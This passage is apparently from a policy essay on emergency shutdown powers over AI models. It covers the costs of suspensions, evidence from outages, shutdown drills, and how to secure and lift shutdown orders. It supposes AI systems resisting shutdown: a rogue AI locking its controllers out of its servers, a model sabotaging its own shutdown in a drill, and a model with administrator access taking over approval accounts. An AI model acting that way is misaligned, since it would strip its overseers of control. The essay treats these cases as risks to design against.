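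Both findings could be right for the periods they cover. A beginner might write more code in the first days without a chatbot, then get stuck on a problem that the chatbot would have explained. Different comparison countries and measures of output could also explain some of the gap. The four-day study is closer in length to a suspension of a few days, but four days just before Easter are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

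Both studies probably understate the harm a similar ban would do now. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, stayed available. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy after the ban, so some people counted as cut off probably still had access.

Share prices suggest a larger effect, but they are harder to interpret. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) rated Italian companies' exposure to ChatGPT by how much of their employees' work it could do or improve, and compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies underperformed the less exposed by about 9 percent, and small and new companies did worst.

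The 9 percent figure does not measure the total value lost to the ban, since the Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. Large listed companies perhaps gained some protection from smaller competitors. The exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly have lowered a company's long-term value that much, so investors were probably pricing in the risk of further restrictions.

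The ban also affected financial analysts. A later paper, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Evidence from outages

AI services also fail by accident, which gives researchers many more cases to study. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours. There were eight between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume was roughly 10 percent below average, and the decline appeared about 30 minutes after an outage began. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He estimates that trading by private investors falls by 5.6 percent during ChatGPT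 outages. These figures show how many people rely on the tool, but delaying a trade for two hours may cost almost nothing.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages since January 2025. By October 2026 it contained 709 disruptions of between one and 24 hours at 17 model developers, 303 of them at Anthropic. The 709 disruptions lasted less than four hours on average. Customers already cope with interruptions of a few hours fairly often, so a restriction that short would be familiar to them, but a three-day shutdown would not.

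Wu used the registry to study 8,997 accounts that run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new programs and completed trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 92 percent. Two days later it was 66 percent. Three days later it rose to 123 percent, which may reflect delayed work but could also be chance. Over all four days, releases were about 15 percent below normal.

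Programs already in use kept trading at 99 percent of their normal rate. They act within milliseconds, too fast to query an AI model over the internet, so the outage affected only the people writing new programs. A hospital agent that has to call the model before each order would stop immediately. An estimate of C should distinguish customers who used AI to build something from customers whose service calls the model while it runs.

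Users lose something when a model is suspended, even if they have a replacement. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes ten heavy users in South Korea who gave up language models for four working days. They put tasks off, dropped some, and accepted lower standards in their writing, and one adjusted schedules or worked overtime. They also said they understood their own work better. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users complained of losing methods they had tuned to that model. Moving customers to a fallback may therefore harm them more than the difference in the two models' test scores suggests.

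Dollar estimates of losses from cloud outages mostly cover what insurers will pay. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025 lasted 15 hours (Coyer and Alafriz, *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, 2025) and affected about 70,000 organisations (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million (Claims Journal, 2025).

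That comes to about $540 to $8,300 per organisation, or $27 million to $415 million for the 50,000 business customers in the invented case. This is only a rough check, because the two groups of customers are different. If a shutdown could cost anything in that range, the value of p at which it becomes better than suspending 30 accounts could be anywhere from 5 to 83 percent.

Estimates were still far apart a year later, when Microsoft's email service went down on November 12, 2026, for 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects several forecasts of insured losses. CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m*).

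Insured losses are also only part of the total. Hinton (2026) explains in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* that policies often pay only after a waiting period of 8 or 12 hours, and that the customer has to prove lost income. Under such a policy, a four-hour suspension of an AI model would produce almost no insured loss, however much work it interrupted.

### The value of lost load

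Grid planners decide how much to spend on avoiding outages using a standard measure called the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour of electricity they wanted but didn't get. Utility Dive quotes the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, calling it a "proxy for the costs and impacts experienced by customers".

Texas surveyed households, businesses and large industrial users to estimate its value of lost load, which came to about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage, according to Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024). At that value, cutting off 100 megawatts for an hour would cost about $3.5 million. ERCOT (2023) told the state regulator that its planning studies before the survey had tried values from $5,000 to $30,000 per megawatt-hour. The regulator has since adopted the survey's estimates, according to Brattle's *Estimating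 the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

The same rule applies to power grids. If cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in Ohio in August 2003 would certainly have prevented the loss of 61,800 megawatts, it was worth doing at any chance of collapse above 2.4 percent. This assumes that both outages would have lasted equally long and cost the same per megawatt.

A single average hides large differences between customers. Small businesses in Texas had a very high value of lost load per megawatt-hour. Sergici, in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*, attributes this to moderate losses divided by very little electricity. For example, a shop that loses $200 in an hour and would have used two kilowatt-hours has a value of $100,000 per megawatt-hour. The value also depends on how long an outage lasts, so the one-hour figure is a poor guide to the Texas power cuts of February 2021,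 which lasted almost three days.

An equivalent for AI could be measured as the cost per hour of outage for each type of use, with separate figures for different lengths of outage and for customers with and without a working fallback. Dollars per unit of text would be a worse measure, because a short answer about a drug dose may matter more than a thousand pages of advertising copy.

If each of the 400 critical services lost $10,000 an hour, three days would cost them $288 million, almost twice the $150 million assumed for all customers together. If fallbacks removed 95 percent of that loss, it would drop to $14.4 million. An authority that knew only the average cost per customer could badly overestimate or underestimate the total loss.

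Surveys would be the quickest way to start estimating the harm from a suspension. Each year, a developer could ask a sample of customers what they would lose if the service were suspended for an hour, a day or three days, and give the authority the results. Researchers could then compare the answers with what customers did during real outages. Customers may exaggerate if they think a high figure will protect them from suspension, and a fast-growing service would need surveys more often. A survey of customers could also miss harm to others, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the service.

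### Costs that arrive later

A false alarm can also make the next real emergency harder to handle. After the June suspension, Elly Rostoum argued in an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that allied governments building on American models had learned how exposed they were. The article notes that many Chinese systems have weaker safeguards and fall outside American export controls. Customers who switch to such a system, or to open weights on their own machines, are harder for the authority to reach in the next emergency.

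In the hypothetical case, if a tenth of the dangerous use moved to where the shutdown couldn't reach it, a full shutdown would prevent 54 percent of the damage instead of 60 percent. That would add $300 million to the damage in the next real emergency, twice the direct cost of the false alarm. Nobody has measured how many customers leave after a suspension.

People who find flaws may also become less willing to report them. After Amazon told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, a company in which it had invested billions lost its main product for almost three weeks. The next company in that position may tell only the developer, or nobody. This is a guess about incentives, since decisions not to report leave little evidence. If it is right, the authority would lose information it needs to estimate p.

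After one false alarm, officials may hesitate to act again. Stock exchanges offer a partial precedent. They raised their triggers for halting trading after the unnecessary halts of October 1997, and the 9 percent fall of May 2010 did not reach even the lowest new trigger. The exchanges had good reasons to raise the triggers, but in correcting the error they had just seen, they became more likely to fail to halt trading when they should.

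Reviewers should therefore judge an official's record over many decisions. An official who acts on ten separate possible emergencies, each with a 30 percent chance of being real, should expect about seven false alarms. If all ten turned out to be real, the estimates were probably too low, and the official may have ignored other emergencies that deserved a response. If officials had to record their estimate of p before acting, reviewers could later distinguish bad luck from bad judgement.

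### When the harm can't be undone

It makes sense to accept many false alarms if the harm they do is temporary and the harm from a missed emergency is permanent. A business whose AI model is wrongly suspended can get it back after three days, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading. A suspension also gives investigators time to learn more, and the authority can reverse its decision afterwards.

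If the loss in the invented case were $5 trillion instead of $5 billion, moving from suspending 30 accounts to a full shutdown would be worth the cost whenever p was above 0.03 percent. The authority could then accept more than 3,000 false alarms for each real emergency.

The weakness of this argument is that no test or expert can reliably tell a 0.03 percent chance from a 0.003 percent chance, yet the choice depends on the difference. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could use the formula to justify stopping any model. Suspending a model could also lead to an unlikely disaster, such as an attack on a water system through a flaw that security staff would have found with that model.

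One method uses no probabilities. For each choice, the official works out how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative, then picks the choice with the smallest regret. In the original case, suspending only the 30 accounts could leave society $351 million worse off than a shutdown if the emergency is real. A shutdown could leave it $150 million worse off than doing nothing if the alarm is false. An official using this method would therefore choose a shutdown, and would do so for every rumour, however weak, so the method is a bad rule for an authority that receives many reports.

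Officials would do better to leave L blank and work out how large it would have to be. If they put p at 1 percent, going from 30 suspended accounts to a full shutdown is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $149 billion. They may be unable to price an epidemic, but they can judge whether the harm they fear is clearly above or below that figure. The company also has a specific figure to dispute.

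Irreversible harm justifies a stop only if the stop would prevent it. Once thieves have published a model's weights, a stop would do almost nothing to prevent the harm, however large it is. The case for a stop is strongest just before the harm becomes irreversible, for example when an intruder has reached the weights but has not finished copying them.

The case for restricting a model on slight evidence also weakens as the restriction goes on, because a mistaken suspension costs more the longer it lasts. At $50 million a day, keeping the model off for a year would cost about $18 billion. Even with a possible loss of $5 trillion, the chance of that loss would have to be almost 4 percent to justify a year's suspension, more than a hundred times the chance needed for three days. A law could therefore allow a stop of a few days on slight but specific evidence of irreversible harm, and demand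 much stronger evidence for each extension.

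## Testing the power and restoring service

Any estimate of how much damage a restriction would prevent assumes that it works when ordered. Someone at the company has to receive the order, confirm that it is genuine, find the right control and use it, and each reseller then has to do the same. If an order passes through ten independent steps that each work 98 percent of the time, the whole process works only about 82 percent of the time. A company that has never tested the whole process can't know which steps are likely to fail.

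A few successful drills are weak evidence that a switch is reliable. A switch that fails 22 percent of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 12 drills in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence takes 59 drills without a failure. No company will cut off millions of customers 59 times, so most tests have to be small and automatic, with a few large ones to check that the parts work together.

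### How markets and grids rehearse

US exchanges test their market-wide circuit breaker on Saturdays, when the markets are closed. OPRA (2025), which distributes prices for US share options, scheduled four tests for 2026. All four cover the halts triggered by falls of 7 and 13 percent. Only the September test includes the 20 percent fall that closes the market for the day, so the most drastic step is tested least often.

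Some trading firms must join at least one test of the market-wide circuit breaker a year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026). The tests cover the restart as well as the halt, so firms also have to process the message that trading has resumed and send orders as they normally would. Each firm then attests that it can do these things or has "attempted to", so a firm whose attempt failed could still sign truthfully.

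Exchanges test their backup sites separately. For the test on October 24, 2026, Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, required the firms it had designated to complete at least two trades on each designated market. *Reg SCI vs Industry Test 2026* (2026), from SIFMA, the trade association of US securities firms, cautions that the test is "not an end-to-end industry integrated test". Testing each institution's backup separately doesn't show that all the backups would work together.

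Grid operators have to rehearse recovery from a blackout without causing one. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators rely on a few "blackstart" units that can start without it and then supply the next station. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* (2017) requires each blackstart unit to be tested at least once every three years, including its ability to start without support from the grid. The test record must state how long the unit took to start and any requirements it failed. Every five years, the operator must also verify the whole restoration plan through tests, simulations or analysis of real events.

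A companion standard, NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* (2017), requires each regional control centre to hold two restoration drills a year. The centre must invite every grid operator and power station in the restoration plans to a drill at least once every two years. The centre's own plan must set criteria in advance for handing control back to the normal operator.

GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, takes place every two years. According to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025), more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48 percent more than in 2023. They practised their emergency plans against simulated cyber and physical attacks for two days, and executives and officials discussed policy on the third day.

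Communication has been a recurring problem in these exercises. Participants in the 2021 exercise found it "severely strained" and warned that this could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. The 2025 recommendations, summarised in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, include better communication between regional control centres and the industry's coordinating council during a large emergency. An AI drill that assumes phones and email are working would not test for this kind of failure.

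### A test programme for AI

An AI service runs around the clock, so a full live test would always interrupt someone's work. The company could instead sell a small, harmless test model through all its usual channels and shut that down. This would check most of the shutdown chain without cutting off real customers, much like starting a blackstart unit in isolation from the grid.

The test's main result should be the time from the order to the model's last response. Suppose the authority sends an order at 10:00. The company blocks new requests at 10:15, the last long answer ends at 10:22, the last agent stops at 10:40 and the slowest reseller cuts off access at 11:35. The correct figure is 95 minutes, though the company might report that it stopped the model in 15. The test should also include a queued batch job.

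The authority could check what keeps running at resellers by opening ordinary accounts with them and sending a harmless request every minute during the drill. It would have to check which model produced each response, since a reseller might have switched to a fallback. It should also weight the results by each reseller's share of traffic, since 57 of 60 resellers could stop within an hour while the other three still carry 30 percent of the traffic. A test agent could also start a harmless program on a rented server to show whether anyone finds and stops it.

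Testing the fallback requires real traffic, or a realistic simulation of it, because retries can quickly make an overload worse. Suppose customers send 1 million requests a minute to a fallback that can answer 900,000. One request in ten will go unanswered. If every customer's program retries a failed request once, the fallback receives about 1.32 million attempts a minute and nearly a third of them fail. One request in ten still never gets an answer, and many others are answered late. A test that moved only 5 percent of customers to the fallback would not reveal this problem.

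Critical customers also need to practise running on their fallbacks. In the invented case, eight services a week could each run their protected function on the fallback for an hour, which would cover all 400 in a year. Because a drill can harm patients if the fallback fails, a hospital should first talk through the steps, then run the drill during a quiet hour with extra staff and a quick way to switch back to the AI system.

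| Test | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use each control on a test account | Daily | Which controls have stopped working |
| Shut down the test model everywhere | Every three months, once a year without warning | Time to the last response, and resellers that keep serving the model |
| Move traffic to the fallback | Every six months | Failed and delayed requests |
| Run each critical service on its fallback | Once a year | Whether the service can continue, and for how long |
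| Joint exercise with the authority, resellers and other developers | Every two years | Whether people can reach one another and agree when normal channels fail |

These intervals are guesses, and the authority should be able to change them as results come in. Daily tests would reach 59 in two months, but they show only that a control works on a test account. Engineers should also practice making repairs without the suspended model, since they may normally use it to find faults.

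### Drills in the American and British proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't expressly require them to test it. The bill's audit begins only after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order. The first full test could therefore come during a real emergency, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security required drills by rule.

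Companies that test anyway would risk little by finding a broken control in a drill, because the bill excuses technical defects corrected within 30 days. But the bill also excludes structured testing from its reporting requirement, so a company would not have to report a model that sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill. The authority would badly need to know about this, and the law should require a report within a day.

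The bill also sets no retention period and no storage or access rules for the model weights and operating records that must be preserved. The preserved weights would be worth stealing, and the records could include private conversations. A law could require encrypted storage until the inquiry ends and give investigators only the records that bear on the incident.

California's expert report recommends "verified containment protocols". "Verified" implies a check, but a statute would have to specify who does the check, how often, and whether reading the company's plan is enough. A timed drill would be much better evidence that the protocols work than a plan would be.

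The British amendment is the most explicit about practising shutdowns. The version in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) calls for secure channels for orders and "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that companies can receive and carry out a shutdown direction. It doesn't define "regular". Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

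An earlier version, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), placed these duties only on data-centre operators. The later version also places them on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. This is an improvement because a data-centre operator can switch off machines but usually can't suspend one customer's account or disable one tool.

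A separate proposal in the June debate could have left customers better prepared. It would have required operators of essential services, among others, to test their systems periodically, document the results and give them to the regulator on request, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The proposal didn't mention AI fallbacks, but a regulator could reasonably have asked about them.

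The British government opposes the shutdown power. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a fair point about models that run abroad, but less so about British data centres or access from Britain.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government put forward its own amendment in October, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same clause as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is right, Britain might be able to check whether a foreign company's shutdown works without being able to order a shutdown.

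### Could attackers use the switch?

A kill switch could cause harm even without a rogue AI, if an attacker or a disgruntled employee used it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy.

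Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes it harder for an attacker to trigger one. Suppose five engineers are authorised, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over each engineer's account during a year. If any one engineer can act alone, the attacker has a 4.9 percent chance of being able to order a shutdown. If two must agree, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. The second approval need not cause a serious delay. If each engineer is reachable within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, at least two of the five will be reachable within that time more than 99.9 percent of the time.

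The calculation assumes that the accounts fail independently. An attacker who breaks into the company's login system might control all five at once, and so might a model with administrator access. The switch therefore needs a separate login system that the model can't reach. A drill should include the Washington Examiner's scenario, in which staff have lost their ordinary passwords.

To protect against impostors, the authority can sign each order with a secret digital key, and the company can use a matching public key to check that nobody has forged or altered the order. Each order should have a unique number and an expiry time, so that the company can reject an old order that an attacker has copied and resent. Since thieves might steal the secret key, the company should also call the authority on a number agreed in advance to confirm each order. Drills should include a forged order, to see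 whether staff reject it, and a genuine one that arrives while the main channel is down.

If the authority has no direct access to the controls, an attacker who breaks into the authority's systems can only send an order, and the company's staff still have a chance to notice that something is wrong. But the company can also stall or refuse a genuine order. The British amendment would allow regulations that let a minister, or someone the minister designates, turn systems off when they reasonably believe that a company is breaking the requirements, which include the emergency exercises, or may be about to. Read literally, the regulations could let a minister turn off a system because its provider had skipped a drill.

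If the first order is refused, it is better to send a second one to the cloud company or data centre, whose staff would carry it out under the same checks. The government would still have no remote control of the system.

Logs can deter insiders and help investigators, though they can't prevent an attack. They should show who sent each order, who approved it, which commands staff ran and when each command took effect. The company should immediately copy the logs to a separate system that neither its engineers nor the model can alter.

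The switch should also be able to stop a function, but not to read the weights or change or restart the model. Anyone who seized the switch could then cause an outage but not steal the model. Lifting a restriction needs approval at least as strict as imposing one, because an attacker might forge an order letting the agents run again.

The security objection is therefore a stronger argument for careful design than for having no law. But a law does add one risk, because if every developer accepted the same kind of order from the same office, a single stolen key could stop several major models at once. The authority should use a separate key for each company and have no command that applies to all of them.

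### Conditions for lifting an order

A time limit doesn't specify what would justify ending a restriction, which was unclear to Anthropic in June 2026. Each order should therefore state from the start the conditions for lifting it.

The conditions for restoring service should describe results that someone can check. For example, a condition might require the company to replace every stolen key and have an outside tester confirm that the old ones no longer work. Requiring the company to "improve its security" would leave too much room for argument. The conditions should also address only the danger in the written finding. If officials could add unrelated demands later, they could use the suspension as a bargaining tool. An official who discovers a new danger should have to make a new finding.

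The British amendment would require a company to complete a "post-mortem" process, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence, before resuming operations. Computer Weekly also describes a requirement for data centres to introduce incident monitoring first. Some check before restart is sensible, but preventing a recurrence may take months if nobody knows the cause. Spain restored power 16 hours after the 2025 blackout, while the expert panel's final report came out the following year. An AI law could likewise accept a tested temporary repair and leave the full explanation to a later inquiry.

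Restoring service in stages limits the damage if the repair fails. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back in stages in June and July, though the first stage depended on who the customers were, not on a test of the repair. The company should also raise usage limits gradually, because customers may return with days of delayed work. If it restricts the service again, it should wait longer before the next attempt, to avoid the repeated pauses that followed reopening in August 2015.

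### From the first block to full service

In the invented case, the company could report by hour 70 that it had seen no new intrusions. That would be weak evidence that the problem was gone, because the order had blocked almost all agents from reaching outside systems since hour 12. The company would have to reconnect some agents to learn whether the repair works.

The first group of customers reconnected needs to be large enough to show whether the fault remains. Between hours 2 and 10, agents in 40 more accounts entered outside networks, or five accounts an hour. If the fault remained and the company reconnected a random 1 percent of customers for eight hours, it would expect only 0.4 intrusions and have a 67 percent chance of seeing none, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the fault was fixed. With 10 percent of customers, it would expect four intrusions and have less than a 2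 percent chance of seeing none. This assumes that the thieves keep working at the same rate. They might wait until everyone is reconnected, so the closer monitoring should continue after the last stage.

| Time | Restriction or stage of return |
|---|---|
| Hour 2 | The company blocks agents in 30 accounts from outside systems |
| Hour 12 | The department head extends the block to all customers' agents for 72 hours and states the conditions for lifting it |
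| Hour 13 | Test accounts show that one reseller's agents still have outside access, and the company withdraws the reseller's key |
| Hour 24 | Hospital agents regain access to their listed medicine suppliers |
| Hour 70 | The company has replaced the stolen keys, and a random tenth of unaffected business customers get outside access back |
| Hour 78 | No intrusions have appeared, so half of unaffected customers have access |
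| Hour 84 | The order expires, and the company restores access for everyone except the 70 affected accounts |
| Hour 108 | The last of the 70 accounts returns, after checks for programs that its agents left running elsewhere |

The department head should publish the order and its reasons within seven days, the deadline the British amendment sets for a report to Parliament. By then, officials can explain why they acted, but they probably won't know how well the restriction worked. A separate public inquiry, run by neither the department nor the company, could report about three months later. The lessons report from the November 2025 GridEx took slightly longer, appearing on March 2, 2026, according to APPA.

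The report to Congress under the AI Kill Switch Act does not have to cover what the order cost or whether it worked. An inquiry should compare the official's recorded estimate of the danger with what investigators later found. It should also compare the time to the last response with the time in drills. It should publish its findings even if the alarm was false, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

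In this case, the inquiry would also have to explain why some hospitals' agents couldn't order medicines between hours 12 and 24. The company learned of that use only after the order had taken effect, because nobody had put it on the list of protected uses. A one-hour drill with those hospitals would probably have revealed the omission.
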